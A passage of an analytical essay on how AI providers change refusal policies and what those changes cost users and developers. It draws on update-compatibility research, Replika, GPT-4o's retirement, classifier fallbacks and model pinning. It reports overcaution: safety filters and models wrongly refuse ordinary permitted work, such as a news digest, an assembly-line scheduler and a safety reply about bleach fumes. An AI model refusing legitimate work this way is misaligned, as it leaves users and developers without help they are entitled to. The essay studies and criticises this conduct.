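The case for adding restrictions faster than removing them depends on how bad the harm is, but providers can easily apply it where the harm is slight. Anthropic took about two and a half weeks to build the filter it added under government pressure. The next release with substantially fewer reported cybersecurity false positives came two months after Fable's return. That release also allowed every user to look for vulnerabilities in source code, which is close to what had alarmed the government. If a company adds a restriction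 after every scare and takes several times as long to remove it, its refusals will become steadily stricter without anyone deciding that they should.

The speed of a change should therefore depend more on how severe and reversible the harm is than on whether the policy is tightening or loosening. xAI should have blocked edits of real people within a day or two, even if that also blocked many harmless edits. If weaker models really could do the same, Anthropic could reasonably have taken longer to address the technique in the Amazon report, and used the time to avoid refusing people who were debugging their own code. A provider should take its time loosening refusals when that relies on a check that doesn't work yet, as with OpenAI's age prediction. Answering a question about a blood test needs no such check, so the provider should loosen those refusals as fast as its own testing allows.

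A provider that tightens refusals in a hurry should also commit to a date for reviewing the new filter. When it narrows the filter, it should publish the rate of missed harmful requests alongside the fall in wrong refusals. Anthropic came fairly close to this for cybersecurity. For biology, where a missed request could do the most damage, it published only the fall in fallbacks.

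## What changes do to users' trust

People learn what a model will refuse mainly by using it. A nurse who has used an assistant for months knows that it explains drug interactions and declines to help forge a prescription, and she plans her work around that. When the provider changes the model's refusals, some of what she learned becomes wrong, and she may not find out until she needs an answer.

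### More accurate but harder to work with

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied what happens when an update contradicts a user's experience, in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* and a shorter workshop paper, *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*. They give the example of a doctor whose AI system predicts which patients will return to hospital. The system is 95 per cent accurate, and she has learned to trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98 per cent accurate but makes its mistakes on elderly patients. The doctor keeps trusting it on those patients and makes wrong decisions about some of them.

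To test this, the researchers hired online workers to sort 150 objects with the help of an AI adviser called Marvin, which started out right 80 per cent of the time. Workers could accept Marvin's advice, which earned 4 cents if right and cost 16 cents if wrong, or work out the answer themselves and earn nothing. Always accepting the advice also earned nothing on average, so workers could make money only by learning which objects Marvin got wrong, such as blue squares.

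Halfway through, the researchers raised Marvin's accuracy to 85 per cent. Compared with no update, teams did better when the update added no new kinds of error, but worse when the remaining errors fell on objects for which workers had learned to trust Marvin.

The effect on a worker's earnings could be large. A worker who knows exactly when Marvin is wrong accepts 80 correct answers in every 100 and earns $3.20. If all 15 of the improved version's errors fall among the 80 objects on which this worker trusts Marvin, the worker earns $2.60 from 65 correct answers and loses $2.40 on the other 15, which leaves 20 cents.

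Workers recovered as they learned the new pattern, so the loss came from the transition. A wrong refusal is also easier to notice than Marvin's bad advice, because the user sees it immediately. The experiment is therefore closer to an update that makes answers worse without notice to users, as with Fable 5's hidden limits, than to one that adds visible refusals.

### Scoring a change in refusals

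Bansal and colleagues measure how well an update preserves what already worked with a compatibility score:

C = cases both versions get right ÷ cases the old version got right

A compatibility score of 1 means the new version gets right every case the old version got right. The researchers retrained simple classifiers on 5,000 examples instead of 200, for tasks such as predicting deaths in hospital. The new versions were more accurate, but their compatibility scores ranged from only 0.40 to 0.76. Penalizing errors on cases the old version got right raised the scores, at first with little loss of accuracy.

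For a change in refusals, someone has to decide which rule defines "right". In the earlier example of the kettle reviews, the provider bans posts by invented customers and starts allowing help with honest reviews. Judged by the new rule, the 10,000 daily requests look like this:

| Requests | Number | Old system right | Both systems right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions and replies | 9,000 | 9,000 | 8,730 |
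| Fake reviews | 300 | 300 | 285 |
| Fake posts | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| Help with honest reviews | 500 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10,000 | 9,300 | 9,015 |

The compatibility score is 9,015 ÷ 9,300, or about 0.97. Accuracy under the new rule rises from 93 to 96.5 per cent, because the new system declines 180 fake posts and helps with 450 honest reviews that the old system mishandled. But it gets 285 requests wrong that the old system got right.

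Users who haven't heard about the new rule will notice more than those 285 mistakes. The provider also intended 630 changes, so the new system treats 915 requests differently from the old one. Better training could remove the mistakes, but even a perfect update would surprise people 700 times a day. The provider can reduce those surprises only by telling people what has changed.

The pattern of mistakes matters as well as their number. Bansal and colleagues found that people learn an AI system's errors more easily when the errors follow a simple, consistent rule. A shopkeeper can work around a model that always declines to mention competitors, but has no rule to learn if the model declines 3 per cent of product descriptions for no obvious reason.

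### Regressions in language models

Later research mostly calls regressions "negative flips". Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, define the negative flip rate as the share of cases the old version got right that the new version gets wrong, which equals 1 − C. They tested five updates of small open models, each of which raised average accuracy by between 4 and 20 percentage points. On one set of programming problems, every update still broke at least 10 of the at most 125 solutions the old model had got right, a negative flip rate of at least 8 per cent.

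Sheng and Lu also looked for warning signs, such as low confidence in the new answer, but none worked best for every task and update. A provider therefore has to test requests to find the ones an update has broken, rather than rely on the model's confidence.

*MUSCLE* (2024), which presents a method for making updates more compatible, found negative flip rates that were in some cases above 60 per cent. Many of these flips came from summarisation, where even a slightly lower score counts as one. Flips were more common when the new model was only slightly better than the old one, so an update meant to change a single rule may still disrupt the model's responses to many other requests.

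ReFrain, from *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026), is the closest of these methods to a change in refusals. It trains a model to decline questions it can't answer from an image, and sets the threshold for declining according to how many previously correct answers the model would lose. A provider adding a ban could likewise decide in advance how many legitimate answers it is willing to lose. However, forbidden requests are harder to label than unanswerable ones, because whether a request is forbidden often depends on what the user intends.

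*A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023) found that as few as five confidently wrong answers reduced people's trust over many later interactions. When the errors concerned one type of question, people trusted the AI less on that type. The experiments tested wrong answers rather than refusals, but wrong refusals could plausibly have a similar effect. If they do, a chemist whom the system has wrongly refused five times may avoid asking it about chemistry even after the provider fixes the filter.

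### Replika's removal of erotic role-play

The best-documented user reaction to a new refusal followed a change to Replika, an app that offers an AI friend or partner. On 3 February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. It gave the company 20 days to comply or face a fine of up to €20 million or 4 per cent of its worldwide revenue. Replika strengthened its age checks and removed its subscriber feature for erotic role-play in every country. Chatbots that had flirted with users the day before now replied "let's change the subject".

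De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, collected 12,793 posts by 3,784 people from Replika forums on Reddit, covering January and February 2023. They compared the posts before and after 3 February:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Posts per day | 93 | 374 |
| Negative posts per day | 23 | 141 |
| Positive posts per day | 24 | 60 |
| Posts mentioning a refund | 0.10% | 3.30% |
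| Posts with terms related to mental health problems | 0.13% | 0.65% |

Negative posts rose from about 25 to 38 per cent of the total. The change in their daily share was 12 percentage points larger in 2023 than in the same weeks of 2022, a large effect (d = 1.12, where d is the difference in standard deviations and 0.8 counts as large). A later Replika update had no similar effect. This is strong evidence that the removal upset the people who post on these forums.

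The evidence of harm to mental health is weaker. The number of posts with terms related to such harm rose from 4 to 63, fewer than one in 150. The researchers also read 100 posts related to serious mental health effects and found that only 34 explicitly described a struggle, though 32 of those blamed changes in the chatbot. People in distress may also have been more likely than others to post.

Two surveys suggest why some users were so upset by the change. In one, 101 Replika users rated themselves as closer to the chatbot than to a close friend, though less close than to a close family member. In the other, 120 users rated how much they would mourn losing various things on a 100-point scale. The average rating was 64 for Replika, 75 for a pet and 47 for a favourite brand. The researchers recruited both groups through Replika's online communities, so the respondents were probably unusually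 devoted users.

On 24 March, seven weeks after the Italian order, the company let people who had joined before 1 February return to their original chatbots, with erotic role-play restored. The Reddit data end in February, so they can't show whether this repaired any trust.

De Freitas and colleagues tested the idea in an experiment with 320 users of AI companions. Participants imagined that an update had made their companion cold or had changed nothing, and some also read that they could go back to the old version. Among those who imagined a cold companion, this option reduced average mourning from 51 to 39 points (d = 0.44). Mourning averaged 8 points among those who imagined no change and had no option to go back, so the option removed a little over a quarter of the increase caused by the cold update. Among those who imagined no change, the option raised mourning from 8 to 16 points. The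 researchers suggest that the option made people suspect a hidden change.

Users can also experience an improvement as a loss. In another experiment, with 302 users, mourning averaged 14 points when an update changed nothing and 21 when it only made the companion better at understanding language (d = 0.36). In both experiments, users only imagined the updates, and people may predict their feelings badly.

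### ChatGPT's routing and the end of GPT-4o

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, until OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Most users immediately lost access to GPT-4o. After protests under the hashtag #keep4o, OpenAI restored it within days.

The model then stayed available, but users who chose it didn't always get it. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) traces the change. On 2 September, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model "regardless of which model a person first selected". On 27 September, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the switch could happen mid-conversation. From early October, OpenAI sent these conversations to an updated GPT-5 Instant if the user had picked a model that doesn't reason before answering, such as GPT-4o. ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they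 asked.

Suppose someone has talked to GPT-4o every evening since their father died. One night they mention that they can't see the point of going on, and another model answers in a different tone. OpenAI had good reason to want its safest model to handle that message. But the user chose a particular model and may experience the switch as rejection at a bad moment. OpenAI had announced the routing 25 days before Turley's post, but announcements are easy to miss, and users won't think to ask about a switch unless they suspect one.

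On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Users had known since August that the company wanted to replace the model, but they got only 15 days' notice of the final date. OpenAI later gave users 30 days' notice for GPT-4.5 and 90 days for o3. Users couldn't fully recover GPT-4o through the API either. According to Wu, its latest fixed snapshot dated from November 2024, and OpenAI never offered one of the later version that ChatGPT users knew.

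### Refusals and personality

Most of this evidence doesn't isolate the effect of a new refusal. Replika removed erotic role-play, but many users also thought their companion had become a different character. Free users, who had never had the feature, complained of changed personalities too. The "cold" companion in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment rejected attempts to spend time together, which combines a refusal with a change of manner.

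ChatGPT's routing changed which model answered but didn't necessarily stop users from getting an answer. GPT-4o's retirement removed a whole model, including its style, abilities and refusals. Protests against the retirement are therefore poor evidence of how people would react if the same model, with the same style, started refusing one more kind of request.

For *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026), two researchers read 1,482 English #keep4o posts from August 2025. About 27 per cent expressed attachment to GPT-4o, 13 per cent described relying on it for work or other practical purposes, and 6 per cent did both. One person who used it as a partner in a creative business called losing it without notice "a huge blow". The posts came from only 381 accounts, so the percentages describe a small and vocal group.

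Lai concludes that taking away users' choice helped turn individual complaints into a collective protest about rights. That is plausible, since many posts demanded the right to pick a model. But people who were already angry may have been more likely to talk about rights, and Lai acknowledges that the data show only associations.

An experiment could separate the two effects by testing an added refusal and a change in the model's tone independently. Until someone runs it, a provider can still avoid changing both at once, because users may blame a new ban for a colder tone introduced at the same time. In January 2026, for example, OpenAI updated GPT-5.2 Instant's default personality separately, through the system prompt.

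### What a refusal tells the user

How a model words a refusal affects how people take it. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) compares five kinds of response: a direct refusal, a refusal with an explanation, a redirection, partial compliance and full compliance. Partial compliance means giving general information but leaving out usable details, without saying so. For example, someone who asks how to unlock another person's phone gets a paragraph about how screen locks work.

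*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) summarises research in which people found brief denials more frustrating and less useful than responses that gave information or redirected them. They also viewed direct refusals without an explanation more negatively than general information that left out the harmful details.

These ratings support OpenAI's move to safe completions, but they measure how people feel about a response, not what they learn from it. A direct refusal at least shows the user where the boundary is. A user who gets partial compliance may conclude that the model doesn't know much about phones, or may keep rephrasing the question. A better response gives the general information and adds a sentence about what it leaves out and why. That explanation matters most just after a rule change, when users' old expectations are wrong.

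An experiment on updates found the same gap between liking an explanation and learning from it. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, had 280 people correct a simple game-playing agent and then judge whether an update had improved it. Some saw the old and new versions in the situation they had just corrected. Others saw them in a situation where the two versions' scores differed most. When the update had made the agent worse overall, people shown the situation with the largest difference chose the better version 73 per cent of the time. Those shown the situation they had corrected did so 42 per cent of the time, which is below chance. The two groups were about equally satisfied with what they had seen.

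Many people who saw the comparisons assumed the agent had improved, even though all of them had been told that updates could make it worse. Solomon and colleagues cite earlier work in which users kept trusting systems that updates had made less accurate. Replika's users reacted very differently, probably because they cared more and the change was obvious. A provider therefore can't take a lack of complaints as proof that an update went well.

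The experiment used a game, not a chatbot, but it suggests a better way to announce a new rule. The notice could explain to the shopkeeper that the model will now polish a real customer's review but will no longer write posts for customers who don't exist. Those two examples would be much more informative than "we have improved our safeguards," from which the shopkeeper can't tell what has changed.

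### Should attachment slow a change down?

Some critics see users' attachment as part of the problem. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a comparison of GPT generations, cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. The paper suggests reading the #keep4o protest as grief and "not a rational assessment of capability loss". The posts about work that Lai collected suggest that this reading is too sweeping, but the warning is reasonable because people can become attached to behaviour that is bad for them. OpenAI listed a reduction in unhealthy emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o.

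Replika's old rules on sexual role-play also did harm. In *AI-induced sexual harassment* (2025), a study of user complaints about the app, 23 people objected to its role-play. Some users reported that it continued sexual role-play after they had said they were minors. That needed to stop immediately, even if the change grieved adult subscribers.

Users' attachment should affect how a company makes a change more than whether it makes one. Replika could have blocked sexual content at once for anyone whose age it hadn't verified, and told everyone else what was happening and for how long. Instead, users reportedly didn't know why the feature had gone or whether it would return. Replika later restored it only for existing users. Because the date a person joined doesn't show their age, this was defensible only if the new age checks worked.

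When the harm is less urgent, as with an outdated writing style, the provider can give people time to adjust and let them switch back to the old version. It should still set an end date, because keeping the old version for the users most attached to it can expose them to its faults the longest.

### Trust in stability and trust in disclosure

Users can trust a model to behave tomorrow as it does today, and they can trust the provider to announce any change and explain it honestly. Every real change to the rules breaks the first kind of trust for somebody, as with the 700 kettle requests, but it doesn't have to break the second. If a nurse reads on Monday that the assistant will stop answering a certain question on Friday, and why, she may disagree with the decision but can still rely on the assistant for everything else.

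Solomon and colleagues cite one study where even a simple update notice helped trust recover after failures. But the evidence is limited, and none of the experiments described here compares an announced change in refusals with an unannounced one. An explanation also helps only if it is true. If a provider calls a new ban a clarification, users who notice have reason to doubt its next announcement too.

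Providers currently give users little basis for this second kind of trust. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined the public documents of nine companies that sell access to their own models. Eight kept a changelog, but fewer than half documented changes in the behaviour of existing versions, and only two flagged changes relevant to safety. None linked a revision of its content policy to a particular version of a model. None of the seven that also ran a chatbot disclosed which dated version was answering. One person did the scoring, although a co-author checked the evidence. A user who meets a new refusal in one of these chatbots usually can't find out whether the rule changed, the model changed or the system made a mistake.

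## What changes do to developers

When a model starts refusing a request it used to answer, a program that relies on it can't reword the request or look elsewhere, as a person could, unless its developer has written code for that case. Many developers discover they need this code only when the refusals begin.

### One request through a product

Suppose a firm sells a tool that helps shops handle customer messages. Every night the tool sends the day's messages to a model, which returns a category, an urgency score and a draft reply for each. One customer writes that she cleaned her kettle with vinegar and bleach and now feels sick. Last week the model would have marked her message as urgent and drafted a reply telling her to get into fresh air and call a doctor. Since then the model's provider has tightened a safety classifier, which wrongly labels her message as a question about making toxic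 gas.

If the model is one of Anthropic's, the firm's software receives a classifier's refusal with HTTP 200, the web's standard code for a successful request, according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*. The field that normally holds the answer is empty, and another field gives "refusal" as the reason for stopping. Code that reads the answer without first checking that reason will crash or save a blank. The message then has no urgency score and may end up at the bottom of the shop's list.

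A developer's alarms probably won't go off when a model starts refusing more requests, because most alarms count errors and refusals aren't returned as errors. In its guide *Handle streaming refusals*, Anthropic tells developers to track refusals separately for this reason. A refused request in an overnight batch is labelled "succeeded".

If the model itself declines, however, it replies in ordinary text, so the software gets an apology instead of the three-field record it needs. A strict program rejects the apology, but a lenient one may store it as the draft reply and send "I can't help with that" to someone who has breathed in chlorine. Checking for the "refusal" code won't catch this. A provider can therefore break a product by moving a rule from the model to a classifier, or back, even if the same requests are refused as before.

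OpenAI returns an error with the code "cyber_policy" when it suspects cyber misuse. Customers who have arranged for OpenAI not to retain their data can get this error in the middle of a streamed answer. Anthropic's classifiers can also stop an answer partway, and developers are supposed to discard whatever has already arrived, although a user watching the reply appear word by word has already read it.

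Stopping partway does more damage when the model is taking actions. For example, if the classifier stops the model after it has paid a refund but before it has recorded the payment, and the software then restarts the task, the customer gets two refunds. Long tasks are more likely to be wrongly blocked. If each step has a 0.2 per cent chance of a wrong block and the blocks are independent, a 50-step task has about a 9.5 per cent chance of at least one (1 − 0.998⁵⁰). In practice, classifiers also read the earlier conversation, so wrong blocks tend to cluster in the same tasks. Fewer tasks fail than if the blocks were independent, but those that do are hard to recover. Anthropic warns that refusals will continue until the developer removes or rewords the offending turn or clears the history.

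A fallback to another model prevents many of these failures. Anthropic's response names the model that answered, so the switch is hidden from the user only if the product ignores that field or doesn't display it. But the weaker model may keep answering for longer than the developer expects, because Anthropic's servers store which model took over for about an hour and usually send later turns of the conversation straight to it. A single badly worded message can therefore leave a customer with the weaker model for the rest of the conversation.

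A sudden change can also overload the fallback model. If a firm sends 100,000 requests a day and the refusal rate rises from 0.1 to 3 per cent, the fallback model has to handle 3,000 requests a day instead of 100. When that model reaches its rate limit, the firm gets the original refusal.

The firm may pay for some refusals. Anthropic charges for refusals that come before any output in three categories, including biology, where it measures few false positives. It doesn't charge for such refusals in cybersecurity, which suggests that in September 2026 it still considered that filter less accurate.

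### Two tools that stopped working

Mike Loukides, who compiles technology trends for the publisher O'Reilly, used a Claude skill (a saved set of instructions for a recurring task) to produce a daily digest of about a dozen well-known news sites. After a couple of months, the skill stopped working, with a message that Sonnet 5's safeguards had flagged the request and could sometimes flag legitimate cybersecurity work. The same skill ran without trouble on Haiku, a smaller Claude model, and GPT-5.6 ran a very similar one.

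When Loukides asked what had happened, Claude attributed the error to the skill's description of Hacker News as covering "vulnerabilities, exploits, threat reporting". Claude had written that inaccurate description. Loukides changed the wording, but the error kept recurring in the original session, even when he asked Claude only to save the corrected file. The skill worked in a new session.

Claude's explanation is plausible but not proven, because Loukides changed the wording and the session together. He also doesn't establish whether Anthropic had changed the classifier, whether he had moved to a newer model, or whether something in that day's conversation pushed the score over the threshold. As a result, he couldn't tell what to avoid next time. He wonders whether a program that tests whether large numbers are prime will one day look like an attack on cryptography.

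The Cursor users who complained about Claude Opus 4.7 at least knew that the model had changed. In the forum thread *Opus 4.7 "blocked under Anthropic's Usage Policy"*, a developer reports that the new model blocked every action on an internal project they had worked on with Opus 4.6 for weeks. Another was writing a scheduler for an assembly line, and the last message the system blocked was "hello!". The system also blocked others from changing a setting from true to false. A Cursor employee explained that the filter checks the whole conversation and the codebase, so a harmless message can trigger it.

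One user in the thread thought the block was correct. His project involved deliberately adding bias to a system, and the model accepted the task once he had explained why. But he had triggered the block repeatedly by writing "Go ahead" to approve a plan that Opus 4.7 had proposed.

Error records make such faults harder to trace. Cursor's error record was labelled "ERROR_OPENAI" although Anthropic had blocked the request. Inspect, a testing tool from the UK government's AI Security Institute, records a final refusal by Claude as "content_filter". Each company between the provider and the user can rename a refusal, so a developer may search for the wrong fault.

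### What a snapshot freezes

Cursor's staff suggested going back to Opus 4.6. Staying on a tested snapshot, which developers call "pinning", is the usual protection against unwanted changes.

The alternative is an alias, a name that always points to the newest version. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the company introduced the alias "chat-latest" on 5 May 2026 for the model then running in ChatGPT, and replaced the model behind it three times in the next three months. OpenAI advises developers to use other models in finished products. In January 2026 it pointed the alias for a small voice model to a snapshot released 29 days earlier, and told developers how to keep using the old one. Going back took a one-line change, but developers who missed the announcement had a different model in their product and no error message to alert them.

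A model's name doesn't always show which kind it is. Anthropic's older models had dates in their names, such as "claude-opus-4-5-20251101", but the newer "claude-opus-5-5" has none.

Even a true snapshot fixes only part of the system:

| Part of the system | Does pinning freeze it? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Yes, until retirement | GPT-4o's November 2024 snapshot |
| Safety classifiers | No | Anthropic's August 2026 update to Fable's biology filter |
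| Account rules | No | OpenAI's thresholds for suspending access |
| Default fallback model | No | Anthropic changes the route when its recommendations change |
| Processing of inputs | Not necessarily | OpenAI's March 2026 correction to how GPT-5.4 reads images |
| Usage policy | No | Both companies' November 2026 revisions |

OpenAI made the change to GPT-5.4 under the same model name and told developers they didn't need to do anything. The change fixed a small bug and may have improved some results. But developers who had adjusted a product to the faulty version would have seen the product's behaviour change without having changed it themselves.

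Pinning a model version blocks some changes to refusals but not others. A ban added through a classifier reaches pinned products immediately, but if the provider lifts a ban by training its next model to be less cautious, pinned products keep refusing. A developer who pins for stability can therefore receive many of the new restrictions and miss some of the relaxations.

### Changed behaviour and lost ability

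*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, is the best-known study of unannounced change. It compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. On a set of 100 sensitive questions, GPT-4 answered 21 per cent in March and 5 per cent in June, while GPT-3.5 rose from 2 to 8 per cent. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52 to 10 per cent.

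Newspaper reports that GPT-4 was getting worse were based mostly on another test. The researchers asked whether 500 numbers were prime, and GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6 to 2.4 per cent. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, pointed out that all the numbers were prime. When they added numbers that weren't, they found that the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "not prime", so neither could really do the task. The test of GPT-4's programs had a similar problem. The June version had started putting formatting marks around its code, which the test counted as errors. With the marks removed, 70 per cent of its programs passed.

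Chen and his colleagues later added composite numbers and still found a drop, from 84 to 51 per cent, which they attributed partly to the June version being less likely to work through the steps when asked. That is again a change in behaviour more than in ability. The study's main conclusion still holds despite the criticism, since a product that ran GPT-4's code directly did break in June. But the remedy depends on the cause, because a developer can strip out formatting marks in an afternoon but can't restore an ability the model has lost.

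The same confusion came back in 2026. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* quotes a senior director at the chipmaker AMD who wrote that Claude "cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering". Anthropic said it had changed Claude Code's default level of reasoning, which users could raise again in a menu. The new default may not explain every complaint, but anyone who compared Claude before and after the change without checking this setting would have measured its effect too.

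New refusals are nearly always changes in a model's behaviour rather than its knowledge. A model that starts refusing to explain how to clean a kettle safely, for example, still has that information. A clearer prompt or an explanation of the request's purpose may therefore bring the answer back, as it did for one Cursor user. If a classifier caused the refusal, rewording may help, but it can also look like an attempt to get round the filter.

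### Testing for what an update breaks

Developers call the usual defence regression testing. They keep a set of requests, run it on the old and new versions, and look at each one that has stopped working. The number of requests they need depends on how small a problem they want to find. If an update breaks a share *p* of requests, the chance that a random test set of *n* requests contains at least one of them is:

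1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A developer needs 29 tests to have a 95 per cent chance of detecting an update that breaks 10 per cent of requests, about 300 if it breaks 1 per cent, and about 3,000 if it breaks 0.1 per cent. A small firm with 50 tests has a 39 per cent chance of noticing that one request in a hundred has stopped working. It can improve its odds by testing requests near the boundary of what the model refuses, such as messages about bleach, instead of choosing them at random.

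Developers used to set a model's "temperature", which controls how random its answers are, close to zero so that repeated tests would differ less. Repeating tests is now harder with Claude models since version 4.7, which, according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, return an error if a developer sets any temperature but the default. OpenAI announced in June 2026 that it would close its testing platform, and gave developers until 30 November to move to another.

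Providers can reduce the number of developers' requests that an update breaks before they release it. MUSCLE trains a small add-on to the new model, using the old model's answers where the new one goes wrong. In an update from Llama 1 to Llama 2, two openly available models, this reduced newly broken answers by up to 40 per cent, which still left at least 60 per cent of them.

Later work suggests that the problem hasn't gone away as models have improved. *ReCatcher*, a 2025 testing framework for generated code by Altaf Allah Abbassi and colleagues, found that GPT-4o was up to 50 per cent worse than the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo at including the lines that load other code. The updates that Sheng and Lu tested in 2026 also broke working programs. None of these studies is about refusals, but they show why a developer can't rely on a provider's statement that a new version is better on average.

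### How long an old version lasts

Pinning gives a developer time, but the time runs out. The providers promise different amounts of it:

| Provider | Promise | Main exception |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, generally available models | At least 6 months' notice of retirement | Safety or compliance concerns |
| OpenAI, specialised variants | At least 3 months | The same |
| OpenAI, preview models | Can be as short as 2 weeks | The same |
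| Anthropic, publicly released models | At least 60 days | Some cloud partners set their own dates |
| Microsoft, OpenAI models on its cloud | At least 12 months of availability, then 6 more for existing customers | New customers lose access after 12 months |
| DigitalOcean, models from several companies | 14 days | It may follow the original provider's schedule |

Anthropic now gives developers little more than its minimum notice before retiring a model. It gave 60 to 62 days for every retirement announced in 2026, compared with 62 to 189 days for those announced in 2025. OpenAI gave six months for GPT-5 but only three for the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 snapshots that it will shut down in January 2027, and its schedule includes no reason for the difference. Some customers may be able to keep a model past its shutdown date by paying for dedicated capacity.

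Customers who get a model through other companies may receive less than sixty days' notice of its retirement. A small business, for example, may use an automation service that buys access to the model from a cloud company, which in turn buys it from the provider. Make, an automation service, told its customers in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* that automated workflows using Claude Sonnet 4 or Opus 4 would fail after that date unless they chose another model. DigitalOcean, which resells access to models, sends its first email two weeks before a model is retired.

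The notices can also be unclear. In the OpenAI forum thread *Clarification needed*, a developer asked whether the end of a dated GPT-5 mini snapshot also meant the end of the general alias. OpenAI's schedule lists both for shutdown, so a team that had pinned the snapshot and planned to fall back on the alias would have lost both on the same day.

Microsoft has the longest fixed period, which is useful to a hospital or bank that needs months to approve any change. Anthropic says it retires models because the expense and complexity of keeping them available grow roughly in line with the number it serves. That is a fair reason not to keep every model forever, but it doesn't explain why 60 days is the right minimum.

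More importantly for refusals, all of these promises cover only a model's retirement. They don't require notice before a provider changes a classifier, a suspension threshold or a fallback route, so a model can start refusing messages about bleach without warning, even if its developers would get six months' notice of its retirement.

### The Pentagon's objection

The US Department of War has taken the argument about dependence further than any other customer. Anthropic's contracts barred using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth demanded that the company allow all lawful uses, and Anthropic refused. On 3 March Hegseth declared Claude a "significant supply chain risk", and three days later the department ordered Claude removed within 180 days.

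On 25 September a federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the decision by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The opinion relies on a 2018 law that lets agencies exclude a product if any person may "manipulate" its design or operation to deny its function. The majority noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from performing tasks for government users. A dispute over whether Anthropic's terms covered an ongoing military operation had also left the department unsure that Claude would work when needed. The judges didn't question Anthropic's motives, but held that motives were irrelevant under the law.

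Anthropic replied that it had no back door or remote "kill switch". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's answer that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and the department can't use systems "that remain trapped in amber". A customer that pins a version can refuse every update for a while, but it will eventually need a newer model, and the provider will have decided what that model declines.

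Judge Henderson dissented, reading the law more narrowly. "Manipulate" appears in a list with "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", so in her view it covers only deliberately subversive and deceptive acts. Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

Her argument seems stronger as a description of the risk. When a supplier writes its limits into a contract, the customer knows what the product won't do and can buy another. Hidden limits, like Fable's in June, are more dangerous because nobody can plan around them. According to Lawfare, the government raised this concern in a separate case, arguing that undisclosed guardrails could endanger troops and civilians. But the fear that a hidden limit might exist could justify excluding almost any AI supplier, since they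 all train and change their models.

In that separate case, a federal court in California on 27 August set aside another designation of Anthropic, made under a different law with a narrower definition of supply chain risk. Mealey's, in *Anthropic Largely Prevails In Suit Over Supply Chain Risk Designation*, reports that the court found a violation of free speech. The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with the California ruling on the narrower law. Both decisions can therefore stand, and neither settles whether a vendor's control over refusals is a security risk in general.

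On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still undecided on 20 November, when Morse predicted that the court would probably grant it, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The exclusion remains in force, and lawyers quoted in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* have advised contractors to consider whether to drop Anthropic's products entirely.

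The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is an imperfect parallel for most developers. The Pentagon objected to limits that Anthropic refused to loosen, while Cursor's users objected to limits that had suddenly become tighter. The Pentagon could also threaten its supplier, which most developers can't. But both depended on limits that someone else controlled, and leaving was slow even for the Pentagon. It called the risk urgent but still allowed up to 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, three times the notice Anthropic gives before it retires a model.

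### Should developers be able to keep an old boundary?

One answer to this dependence would be to give developers a right to keep the old refusals for as long as they want. Anthropic offered something close to this in 2025, when it told developers who often got refusals from Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.1 that they could try Sonnet 4, which had "different usage restrictions". That option ended when the company retired Sonnet 4 in June 2026.

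The arrangement was sensible because the older boundary came with an older model, which would have been less useful than the new one to anyone trying to misuse it. That protection works only where the harm requires a strong model. Making the Grok images of undressed strangers didn't require one, so an old image model with an old boundary would have done just as much damage.

A general right to keep the old boundary would also undo many bans. Suppose users of 100 apps send a total of 200 requests a day for posts from invented customers, and the provider bans such posts. One app keeps the old boundary. If half of the people who are refused elsewhere switch to that app, the model will still answer about 100 of the 200 requests, even though the other 99 apps follow the new rule. The app's developer gains business, and shoppers who have never heard of the app read the fake posts.

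Who bears the harm is therefore a better test than how much the developer would like to avoid the change:

| Case | Who bears the harm | Keep the old boundary? |
|---|---|---|
| The provider loosens a rule, but a school app wants to go on refusing | Mostly the app's own users | Yes, unless it withholds urgent help |
| The provider adds a default against graphic violence, and a publisher sells horror fiction to adults | Readers who chose it | Yes |
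| The provider blocks more security work, and a firm tests its clients' systems | Strangers, if an attacker gets the same access | Only with checks on who is asking, as in an access programme |
| The provider bans posts by invented customers | Shoppers | No |
| The provider bans sexual images of real people | The people pictured, permanently | No, not even for a day |

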